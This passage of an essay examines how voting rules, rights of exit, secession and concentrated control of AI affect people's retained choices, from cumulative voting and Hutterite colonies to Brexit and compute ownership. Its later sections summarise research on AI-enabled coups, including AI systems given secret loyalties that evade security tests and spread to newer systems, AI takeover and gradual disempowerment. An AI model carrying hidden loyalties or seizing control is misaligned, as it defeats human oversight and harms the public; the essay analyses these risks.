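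The usual American remedy has been to draw districts in which a minority forms the majority. Demos' *Voting Rights and Representation in the Aftermath of Louisiana v Callais* (2026) describes how mapmakers can instead weaken a minority by splitting it among several districts or by packing it into one so that many of its votes are wasted. In The New Republic's *Trump and the Supreme Court Are Crushing Black Power*, Jake Grumbach says the Supreme Court's Callais ruling cut back Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the provision behind majority-minority districts. Guinier had already objected, in *Tests of Political Fairness*, that drawing districts by race has the government assign people to groups. Cumulative voting instead lets voters choose their own allies at each election.

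Neither method changes how the council makes decisions after the election. If the two minority members of a five-seat council face three opponents who never compromise, they lose every vote three to two. Their seats may therefore add little to the minority's choices, which is also why they take little away from the majority's. Seats help the minority most when members bargain or when the council divides up something like a budget. A minority that controlled 40% of a budget would take away a significant share of the majority's choices.

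Guinier got the idea of taking turns from her four-year-old son. They were looking at a magazine in which four children wanted to play tag and two wanted to play hide-and-seek. Asked which game the children would play, he said both, with tag first. Among our five voters, taking turns lowers the average from 60% to 52% and raises the worst-off members from 0% to 40%. Taking turns requires a series of decisions of similar importance, and the majority has to accept some choices it opposes.

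That departure from equal voting power troubles some egalitarians. Mráz (2023) argues that permanent minorities should have equal status, with as little departure from equal power as possible. The limited remedies, such as local control over a few matters or a veto over a short list of rights, fit this aim better.

### Voting between nations

Decisions for humanity usually pass through governments. Suppose each nation holds a majority vote and sends a delegate who casts the nation's whole vote in an assembly. Penrose asked how much power each delegate should have for every person to have the same influence on the result.

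Under his assumptions, people in different nations have equal influence when each delegate's power is proportional to the square root of the nation's population. In a nation of N people who vote independently, each person's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 0.8 divided by the square root of N. That is about 1 in 1,250 with a million people and about 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. The larger nation's delegate therefore needs ten times as much power to give people in both nations equal influence. If power were proportional to population, that delegate would have a hundred times as much, and each person in the large nation would have ten times the influence of someone in the small one. If the delegates had equal power, people in the small nation would have ten times the influence instead.

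Penrose's square-root rule concerns voting power, which can differ greatly from the number of votes a member holds. Napel's example is a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority, so all three have equal power. *Voting in the European Union* describes a party with 55% of the seats, which has all the power because it never needs an ally.

The rule also depends on people within a nation voting independently. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) points out that if everyone in a nation votes the same way, each person's power falls in proportion to N instead of its square root. The large nation's delegate should then have a hundred times as much power. Whether a treaty treats individuals equally can therefore depend on how much people in the same nation think alike, which changes over time.

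Equalising people's chances of being decisive does not help a persistent minority within a nation. The nation's delegate casts the minority's share of the vote for the policy the minority opposed. A minority's influence also depends on where its members live. Suppose an assembly represents three nations of three people each, and three of the nine people belong to a minority that the other six always oppose. The minority controls one of the three delegates if its members all live in one nation, but none if one member lives in each. A nation that keeps losing may be able to leave, as the UK left the European Union, but people scattered across several nations have no delegate who could withdraw them.

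### Losses that later votes can't reverse

Losing a vote matters less if you may win the next one. In the group of five with independent opinions, each person loses about 31% of votes under simple majority, and the chance of losing five in a row is only about 0.3%. For the two people who always face the same three opponents, that chance is 100%. The group as a whole isn't locked in, because it can repeal any law it passes, but the two can't repeal anything themselves, so a law the three support lasts as long as the three want.

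An irreversible decision removes the protection that changing majorities normally give minorities. Even with independent opinions, people who lose such a vote can't reverse it later, and neither can people born afterwards, who had no vote. Some majorities have made their own power hard to reverse. Levitsky and Ziblatt describe how the party that led Tanzania to independence used its majority to establish single-party rule, and how Hungary's Fidesz used the parliamentary supermajority it won in 2010 to rewrite the constitution and the election rules. They recommend stricter requirements for changing basic rights and procedures, such as a two-thirds vote or approval by two successive parliaments.

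A high threshold can also cause lock-in if it applies to undoing a decision. Suppose three of the five can pass a law but four must agree to repeal it. Of the 32 possible vote patterns, 16 would pass the law but only 6 would repeal it, so one narrow majority can bind a later one that disagrees. To keep options open, the higher threshold has to apply to the step that is hard to reverse.

Sometimes doing nothing is the irreversible step. If four of five townspeople must approve the money to save the valley's last fish, two opponents can block it, and the fish can be lost permanently. Two opponents could also block a dam under the same rule, but the town could still build it later.

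## The right to leave, and who can use it

Defenders of an arrangement often tell people who dislike it to leave. If leaving is possible, outvoted people lose less than it seems, because they can move somewhere that decided differently. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any citizen who disliked them could have taken his property and left. The argument depends on people actually being able to leave and take their property with them.

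### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving it, as when a customer switches brands. Voice means trying to change it from within by complaining, protesting or voting. Exit needs nobody else's agreement, but it can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. Hirschman argued that this was because the customers who cared most about good service moved to the trucks and stopped complaining, while public money covered the lost revenue. People who leave can therefore make things worse for those who stay.

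Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that democratic theorists have been too quick to dismiss exit as something for markets. He thinks the ability to leave can be an effective form of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for people without a voice. For example, a cleaner with no say in how her firm is run has some influence over her manager if she could easily find another job, even if she never resigns. She has much less if the manager knows she can't afford a week without pay.

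Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, argues that people who leave a legal system they consider unjustified can also push the state to change its laws, sometimes more effectively than by deliberating. Somin (2012), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, argues that a person who moves to another state is very likely to affect which government they live under, whereas a single vote almost never does.

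According to a Cato Institute essay on foot voting, "My ability to vote with my feet does not diminish yours." This is roughly true where the destination has room and nobody controls entry. The essay's best-known example is the movement of millions of African Americans out of the segregated South. The claim is false where places are limited, as in Cohen's locked room. In some years, more than 20 million people, counting family members, have entered the US diversity visa lottery for at most 55,000 visas, fewer than one for every 350 people.

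### A society of islands

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes the most ambitious case for exit in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a group of islands, each a community with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. Norton's summary in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003) is that minority groups get no special rights but may run themselves illiberally, and members who don't like it can leave.

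In *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, Fagan (2006) sets out Kukathas's argument for the right to leave. Many liberals want the state to ensure that every community lets its members question its traditions. Kukathas objects that some communities don't value personal autonomy, and that even people who do value it owe much of what they cherish to whim and accident. He concludes that the state should not try to reform these communities, but that no authority may force anyone to join or stay in one. In his view, each person therefore has one fundamental right, to leave, whether or not the community recognises it.

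If Kukathas is right, measuring retained choice becomes much easier. We could check that each community's members were allowed to leave and then count the options outside as available to all of them, without examining the community's internal rules.

### Women who may leave but can't

Kukathas had defended a right of exit since the 1990s, and Susan Moller Okin answered his earlier writings in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many of the groups that concern her, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early that their role is to obey. A woman raised this way may have no income and nowhere to go. Okin adds that being unable to leave also weakens a woman's voice within the group, since the others don't have to bargain with her. Even a woman who can leave may have to give up her family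 and her faith to escape one practice.

Fagan illustrates the problem with Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. These women had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else. But their religion forbade divorce and remarriage, and their parents often wouldn't take them back because of the shame. Fagan distinguishes three kinds of constraint on leaving:

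- The community forbids what the person wants to do.
- The community allows it but punishes it, for example by banishment.
- Leaving would cost the person their sense of who they are.

Fagan thinks defenders of exit have an answer to prohibitions and punishments but overlook the loss of identity. He also warns against assuming that people who stay are satisfied, since an upbringing that makes it hard to leave also makes it hard to object. A measure based on how many people leave would make this mistake.

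Kukathas replies that freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, not on what those preferences are or how people came to have them. He has a point, because someone who would lose a lot by leaving is not always trapped. An employee who gets a large pay rise would give up more by quitting, but can still quit.

Kukathas's reply works better against the objection that leaving means losing one's identity than against the objection that some people lack the means to leave. A contented wife who could leave has that option although she will never use it, but a wife with no money and nowhere to sleep lacks it, even if the law allows her to leave. The hard case is a woman who has the means to leave but can't imagine doing so. Kukathas would count her option in full, while Heitzig and Potham's measure would count it for less, because it uses a model of how people actually behave.

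### Minorities inside minorities

In *Rights of Exit* (1998), the philosopher Leslie Green observes that churches, ethnic groups and families impose restrictions that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them on its citizens. Hardly anyone thinks that the right to emigrate makes free speech at home unnecessary. So to show that exit is enough in a church or an ethnic group, Kukathas would have to show that leaving one is much less risky than leaving a country. Saying that people may freely take large risks would not show this.

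Green uses the term "internal minorities" for the people at risk, who include women, dissenters, gay people and others who are a minority within a minority. A rule that protects the group from the wider society can leave these members unprotected from the group itself. Green notes that Kukathas at one point forbids communities to treat members in cruel, inhuman or degrading ways, but finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Once there is one such limit, exit is no longer the only protection, and we have to ask why there shouldn't be other limits.

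The best reply is that the state may be worse. Governments have often claimed to be freeing members of minorities while damaging their communities. In one of Green's own examples, a 1995 Canadian case about Indigenous women who had lost their status by marrying outsiders, there was evidence that the exclusion came from a federal law, the Indian Act, and not from traditional custom. This is a good reason to be careful about intervention, but it doesn't make leaving any easier, so it gives us no reason to count options that people don't have.

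### Leaving with nothing

*Hofer v. Hofer*, a 1970 Supreme Court of Canada case, shows how property rules can determine whether people are able to leave. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled two men who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of the assets they had spent their lives helping to build. The court refused, upholding the colony's religious autonomy.

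Hutterites have almost no chance to save money to leave. In the tax case *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Court of Appeal described how trustees receive a colony's income for the common benefit and each member gets only subsistence. The court held that members owed tax on their subsistence but not on a share of the profits. Members who leave also lose their homes. Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion* quotes a later judgment that cited Hofer and held that people whose membership has validly ended have no right to stay in the colony.

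Justice Pigeon, dissenting in Hofer, argued that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church can't make rules that take this freedom away. According to Halley's *Culture Constrains*, the philosopher Will Kymlicka takes a similar view and regards the Hutterites' common property as conflicting with individual autonomy.

The colony has a serious reason not to pay every leaver a full share. Suppose 100 people own land and machinery worth 10 million. The colony could pay one leaver a share of 100,000 without much trouble. If 40 left, it would have to find 4 million and would probably have to sell land, and those who stayed might lose the communal life they had chosen. Paying full shares to everyone who leaves would protect each person's option to leave but threaten an option that people can have only together. A fixed grant of 10,000 each would cost 400,000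 for the same 40 people. It would not be a fair return on a lifetime of work, but it would cover a deposit and a few months' food, which is closer to what a person needs to be able to leave.

Canadian courts later gave members some protection over how they are expelled. Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters* describes a 1992 case in which another colony had expelled members without letting them respond. The Supreme Court ruled against the colony, saying that judges may not settle purely spiritual questions but will step in when civil or property rights are at stake. This helps members who want to stay, but not those who want to leave and have no money.

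### Who can cross a border

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but not the right to enter another. The United Nations estimated that 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Most of the rest probably prefer to stay, but when Gallup asked adults around the world in 2023, 16% said they would like to move to another country permanently.

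Access to other countries depends heavily on nationality. In January 2026, the Henley Passport Index listed 192 destinations that Singaporeans could visit without arranging a visa in advance, and 24 that Afghans could. These figures overstate people's ability to leave, because they cover short visits and not the right to settle or work.

Suppose all 1,000 people in a town have a legal right to leave. Only 300 can pay for the journey, and the one country that would take them admits 50 a year. We could count 1,000, 300 or 50 people as able to leave this year, depending on whether we record legal rights, ability to pay or places available. If the 50 who go include the town's only doctor, the other 950 lose their doctor. To avoid counting options people don't have, a measure has to record whether there is a destination, what it costs to get there, who can pay, and whether the option would remain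 if many people used it at once.

### When a country leaves

An exit by a group can also take exits away from its members. On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted on whether to leave the European Union, with these results:

| Place | Leave | Remain |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| England | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Wales | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Scotland | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| Northern Ireland | 44.2% | 55.8% |

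The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, and free movement ended on 31 December that year. Until then, British citizens had a broad right to live and work in 28 countries, including the UK. They now have that right in two, the UK and Ireland, a fall from about 4.8 bits to 1. They can still apply for visas elsewhere, and as tourists they can spend up to 90 days out of any 180 in most of the EU. Those who already lived in an EU country generally kept the right to stay there, but not the right to move to another.

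Even before 2021, not everyone could use these rights. People without a job generally needed enough money to support themselves if they wanted to stay longer than three months. The losses were also uneven. Most people born in Northern Ireland can claim Irish citizenship, and those who claim it keep their rights in all 28 countries. A neighbour who moved there from England and has no Irish family lost those rights in 26 of them. More than 400 million citizens of other EU countries lost the right to move to the UK, and very few of them could vote in the referendum.

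The British state gained powers in return. Parliament can now decide which EU citizens may settle in the country, and the government can make its own trade agreements. EU courts and new EU laws no longer bind most of the country, though Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods. But the state lost its votes on EU laws, which British exporters have to follow when they sell to the EU.

Supporters of leaving can fairly say that these powers belong to the voters, who can now remove the people who make immigration and trade policy. This is a gain in collective choice, but using the powers takes a parliamentary majority, whereas a British nurse could move to Spain in 2019 without anyone's permission. The UK as a single chooser may well have gained options, even though most citizens, including people who voted to leave, lost some that they could use alone. The measure can't determine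 whether the exchange was worthwhile, but it should record both the gain and the loss.

### Scotland's claim to leave

In September 2014, Scotland voted against independence from the UK by 55% to 45%. During the campaign, opponents of independence argued that staying in the UK was the way to stay in the EU. Two years later, according to *Proposed second Scottish independence referendum*, 62% of votes in Scotland were against leaving the EU, but the UK-wide vote to leave prevailed.

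Scotland can't leave the UK on its own authority. McHarg explains in *Legal mechanism for triggering any independence referendum* that the Acts of Union of 1707 declare the union permanent and provide no way to dissolve it, so independence requires an Act of the UK Parliament. In 2022, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament can't hold an independence referendum without Westminster's permission. Northern Ireland, by contrast, has a legal route to a vote on leaving. The Scottish Parliament's *"Clear pathway" should be negotiated urgently* (2026) reports that most members of one of its committees wanted the Scottish and UK governments to agree on a route for Scotland.

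The Institute for Government's *How could a second referendum on Scottish independence happen?* describes the position after the Scottish election of May 2026. The Scottish National Party fell short of a majority, but it and the Greens, who also support independence, together won 73 of 129 seats. On 26 May, the Scottish Parliament voted 72 to 55 to ask for the power to hold a referendum. Polls show the public almost evenly divided.

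The prime minister, Andy Burnham, refused to allow a second referendum on Scottish independence. Holyrood's *Scottish Government publishes new independence bill* (2026) reports that Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, went ahead with a bill in August anyway. Burnham seemed to soften on 9 September, and Hughes (2026), in *Burnham sets out conditions for second Scottish independence referendum*, understood him to mean that a vote could happen if public opinion showed demand for one. But the Prime Minister's Office's *PM meeting with First Minister of Scotland* (2026) stated on 30 October that a second referendum was "off the table". McWilliam (2026), in *When IndyRef2 is a question of law*, objects that nobody can depend on a constitutional right that changes with a prime minister's wording. Scotland as a unit currently has no way to leave the UK, and the prime minister alone can keep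 it that way.

Scottish voters would also have to choose independence before knowing most of the terms. The Scottish National Party wants an independent Scotland to join the EU, which would need the consent of all 27 members. According to the Institute for Government, membership would create new trade barriers with England, and public spending in Scotland exceeded tax revenue by about £4,700 per person in 2024/25.

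### A smaller country with a minority of its own

Secession can reduce the number of people who are outvoted. In 2016, about 1.66 million people in Scotland voted to remain in the EU and 1.02 million voted to leave. If Scotland had decided for itself, about 640,000 more people there would have got their way. In general, when each region can settle a single yes-or-no question separately, following the majority in each region satisfies at least as many people as imposing one answer on all of them.

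If Scotland had decided on Brexit separately, the 1.02 million people there who voted Leave would still have lost, despite being on the winning side in the UK as a whole. Independence would also leave some people outvoted. About two thirds of voters in Orkney and in the Scottish Borders rejected it in 2014. If Scotland left the UK after a narrow vote, people in those areas would have much the same complaint against the Scottish government that it now has against the UK government. Letting those areas leave too would create the same problem for their own minorities. The splitting would end only when everyone in each unit agreed or each unit had one member, and by then the units would be too small to run a railway or an army.

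A few days before Quebec voted on sovereignty in October 1995, the Cree, an Indigenous people whose lands cover much of the province's north, held their own referendum, and about 96% voted to stay with Canada. Quebec as a whole then rejected sovereignty with 50.6% of the vote. If slightly more people had voted yes, the Cree could have claimed a right to leave Quebec for the same reasons Quebec gave for leaving Canada.

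A group may have a weaker claim to exit if it already has a strong voice. The Scottish Parliament's *Democratic pathways to a second Scottish independence referendum* includes a passage from the Canadian litigation over Quebec's right to secede, according to which Quebecers had held the office of prime minister for nearly 40 of the previous 50 years. The Supreme Court of Canada concluded in 1998 that Quebecers were not shut out of government and had no right under international law to secede unilaterally. It also said that if a clear majority voted to leave, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate. The ruling gives a minority a way to leave, but requires it to take account of the people it would leave behind and those it would take with it.

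### Nowhere else to go

All these exits lead to somewhere with different rules. John Locke, in a passage that Green quotes, held that a person who hadn't expressly consented to a government could join another commonwealth or start a new one in an empty place. Kukathas wrote in a 1992 article that the most important condition for a real freedom to leave a community is a wider society open to people who want to leave. That condition can't be met if one arrangement covers the whole world.

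Hirschman had already noticed a smaller version of this. Parents can move their child to a private school, but they go on living among people whom the public schools educated. Some global decisions would affect everyone, including those who opted out. If a group of countries cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, any of them could withdraw from the agreement, but its people would still live under the same dimmed sky. A legal right to withdraw would add very little to their options.

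Having no other country to go to also affects people who would never have left. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government would be more stable than earlier dictatorships because its subjects could not compare their lives with those of people in freer countries. It would also have no rival states to fall behind and no refugees to embarrass it.

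Past regimes eventually ended, because rulers died and their successors changed course. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this may not continue, because AI that can do everything people can do would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. If so, people who couldn't leave such a regime couldn't expect to outlast it either.

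A worldwide arrangement could still preserve some ways to leave if its founders planned for them. They could let regions opt out of particular rules, leave some territory outside the arrangement, or make the whole arrangement expire unless people renew it. An expiry date would let everyone leave together without having to move, but it would do less for a minority, since the majority could renew the arrangement every time. None of these provisions would help if the people in charge could cancel them.

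## When a few people hold humanity's options

Whether the people in charge can cancel such protections depends partly on how many of them would have to agree. Very capable AI could reduce that number while expanding what humanity as a whole can do. Imagine a country of farmers who can each grow wheat or barley and can do nothing about drought. A company then builds AI systems that can redesign crops, bring rain and run the farms, and its chief executive directs all of these systems. The country now has more possible futures, including some that every farmer would welcome. But the farmers can't bring about any of the new ones, and those who have sold their land can't even choose between wheat and barley.

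Control over humanity's options can narrow in several ways. A small group might seize it. A few firms or states might lawfully accumulate it. Or people might keep their votes and offices while automated systems make more and more of the important decisions.

### The effective number of controllers

Counting everyone who has some control doesn't show how unequal their shares are. The effective number of controllers does. To find it, square each controller's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

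effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Ten controllers with 10% each give an effective number of 10. If one has 70% and thirty others have 1% each, the squares of their shares add up to 0.493, and the effective number is the inverse of that sum, about 2, although there are 31 controllers. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration, and the political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera used its inverse in 1979 to count political parties.

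Squaring is only one way to weight the shares. If we ignore their sizes, the answer is 31. If we use entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, the answer is 5.1. If we divide 1 by the largest share, the answer is 1.4.

People with no share don't affect these figures. The effective number would be about 2 whether the 31 controllers were the whole population or ruled over eight billion others. The formula also leaves out how decisions are made. Under majority rule, the actor with 70% decides everything. The members of Napel's three-member council have equal power, but its effective number is 2.6 because they hold unequal shares of the votes.

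### Seizing control

People who plan a coup normally need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president, leaving nobody who could refuse an order. Someone inside an AI company could also give its systems a secret loyalty. Those systems might pass an army's security tests, enter service and later take part in a coup. They might also build the same loyalty into newer systems they help develop. Or a small group could keep sole access to AI that surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gather power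 until nobody could resist.

Someone counting controllers could easily miss the first two dangers. A country may have dozens of generals and ministers, each formally in charge of a separate force. But if one person controls the machines in all of those forces, the effective number of controllers is already 1 before the coup begins.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest ones, and buying AI for critical services from independent suppliers. These remedies make sense because a small group gains much less from its AI systems if parliaments, courts and rival companies have comparable ones. We can't judge how likely a coup is from the mechanisms that could make one succeed.

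The plotters might not keep the power they seized. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust their AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep the AI in check. An AI system with its own goals could then take over, leaving no human in control.

### Gathering control lawfully

Control can concentrate without anyone breaking the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a small lead could widen by itself if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose a country's economy takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one, and a rival follows the same path one year behind. At first the leader's economy is about 9% larger. After 15 years it is twice as large, because the leader has just completed a doubling that the rival is about to begin. If both had kept growing at their original rate, the lead would have stayed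 at about 9%. A country or company could also use a temporary lead to claim sources of power that nobody has exploited yet, making its dominance permanent.

AI companies also have influence that doesn't appear in their financial accounts. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he expects people to leave more and more of their decisions to AI systems. These systems have a lot of discretion, and a few people inside a handful of companies decide how they use it. Those people could influence millions of users at once, without giving anyone an order, by shaping which considerations an AI adviser raises first and which it leaves out.

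### Who has the computing power

Computing power is easier to count than influence of this kind, since most of it comes from specialised chips whose sales researchers can estimate. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google owned about a quarter of this total and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

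The shares of the five American companies are roughly 25% for Google, 17% for Microsoft, 13% for Amazon, 10% for Meta and 6% for Oracle. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.122, which gives about 8 effective owners if every other owner's share is tiny. If one company owned all the Chinese chips and another owned all the chips left over, there would be about 5.5 effective owners.

Counting countries instead of companies gives a different answer. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, which gives about 1.7 effective countries. Unlike the company figures, which are based on who owns the chips, these are based on where the clusters are.

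Other stages of the industry are more concentrated than ownership is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025. Even if those three had equal shares, the market would have fewer than four effective suppliers.

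| What we count | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Foundries making the chips | just over 1 |
| Countries containing the clusters | about 1.7 |
| Companies supplying language models to businesses | at most 3.9 |
| Companies owning the chips | about 5.5 to 8 |

None of these is the number of people or organisations in control of AI. The foundry could stop supplying chips, but it can't tell its customers what to compute with them, so in Coleman's terms it has much more power to prevent action than to initiate it. A government may be able to overrule an owner by refusing an export licence or seizing a data centre.

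The owners of computing power also differ from its users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, but this could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% between them, and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their joint share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If they divided that share equally, there would be about three effective users.

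The percentages are an imprecise measure of who owns the chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre may count as one company's even if outside investors own part of it. The Chinese category covers companies, which aren't necessarily state-owned, and leaves out smuggled chips. Counting chips by company also doesn't show how much control any one person has. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, but no single shareholder has a comparable position at Microsoft.

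Finally, the same amount of computing power can matter much more in some uses than in others. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and adverts people see. A much smaller number of chips guiding an army's drones could do more to determine who rules a country.

### Keeping the vote and losing the influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. They argue that institutions serve people because people steer them openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and thinking. That dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, the dependence ends, and the open forms of control also weaken.

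David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers' wages and spending. A month-long general strike costs it nearly 7% of a year's revenue. If automation cuts the workers' contribution to 5%, the same strike costs it 0.4%. Everyone still has a vote, but the government has much less to fear from ignoring them between elections or cancelling the next one.

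*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, compares a world where a few people hold humanity's options to countries that live on oil revenue and have little incentive to look after their people. The paper's claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But Saudi citizens can't vote their rulers out, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about choice than about poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive this kind of revenue if they are there first.

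Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. They also argue that losses in one area speed up losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers might lobby for laws that favour automation, while AI-made media persuade voters that those laws are sensible.

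*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work can gradually move away from what people want while humans still put their names to it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines this process ending with elections that continue while representatives approve whatever automated systems recommend. Governments have spent years reacting to visible crises, so they have lost the staff who could have planned ahead or challenged the recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to regain control falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions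 and reserving some attention for less visible problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years. These dates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts.

The British monarchy shows how far formal authority can exceed real influence. Every Act of Parliament still needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarchs lost their power after open conflict, in which their opponents executed one king in 1649 and drove out another in 1688.

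In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of conflict. He argues that they include feedback that worsens matters but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to take away people's influence could likewise set off strikes, new laws or worse, long before the belief came true.

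Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna reported that an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The quality of service then fell, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive promised to rehire staff. This supports Jedlička, but the reversal depended on customers being able to go elsewhere and on trained people still being available to hire. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, both conditions weaken as automation spreads, so opposition has to come early to work.

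Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand over decisions. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on AI that doesn't do what its owners want or end with a few people holding power. If AI systems serve their owners well, the owners have strong reason to notice and correct any loss of control. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise expects concentrated human power, or AI with goals of its own, to be more likely than everyone being completely disempowered.

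The objection is weaker where owners compete. A general who insists on checking every AI recommendation may lose to one who doesn't, so both may stop checking although neither wants to. Who is right also makes little difference to most people. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ at 1, a world where eight billion people have no choice scores almost the same as one where a single person can choose among a billion outcomes and everyone else has no choice. In the second world, though, the ruler could still decide to give some control back.

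According to Chin and colleagues, part of the difficulty is that humanity has "no defined locus of authority". It also has no explicit objectives, and its goals emerge from billions of people and institutions influencing one another. As a result, many separate decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself, can add up to a loss of control that nobody chose, and nobody is responsible for tracking their combined effect.

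### Will later people decide better?

If control might be lost in any of these ways, we can't assume that people in the future will be able to correct our mistakes. A common argument for preventing human extinction relies on that assumption. According to this argument, if we aren't sure whether humanity's future will be good, we should make sure humanity survives, because later people will know more and can still decide whether humanity should continue, a choice that extinction would remove.

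*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several replies. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz consider whether later people could decide not to settle space if doing so would cause great harm. They think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. Such agents wouldn't stop, so the option has little value where it would matter most. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think reducing extinction risk is good on balance, but for other reasons.

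Suppose, for illustration, that settling space is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that stopping is worth 0. If the people in charge would stop whenever settlement is worth −10, the option to stop is worth 5 on average. Now suppose the people in charge are equally likely to be careful or indifferent. Under careful people, settlement would go badly 10% of the time, and they would stop it when it did. Under indifferent people, it would go badly 90% of the time, and they would carry on anyway. The option to stop is now worth only 0.5 on average, although the overall chance of settlement going badly is still 50%.

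Lukas Gloor makes a similar point about views that give priority to preventing suffering. If thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course control the future, they will already have averted most bad outcomes. The worrying cases are those where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that even well-meaning civilisations might be unable to coordinate once they have spread across astronomical distances.

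Gloor concedes that the remaining option value still raises the importance of reducing extinction risk "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly. There would still be some suffering to prevent after long reflection, and later people will know more and might discover considerations that change the whole question. His concession seems right, because the option in the example above is still worth 0.5, and it would be worth more if careful people were more likely to be in charge.

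One commenter on the post says the argument works best when the options you keep open are your own. You can usually expect your later self to share most of your aims, although you might become more selfish or lose your ideals. But "humanity as a whole is a very different agent from myself", the commenter writes. Another commenter points out that the options kept open include losing control and causing a disaster.

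A third commenter objects to the post's title, because the replies concern preventing extinction and don't show that keeping options open is useless in general. Preventing a small group from taking permanent control also keeps options open. The replies strengthen the case for preventing this, since the value of survival depends on who can choose afterwards.

### Why some control may need to be concentrated

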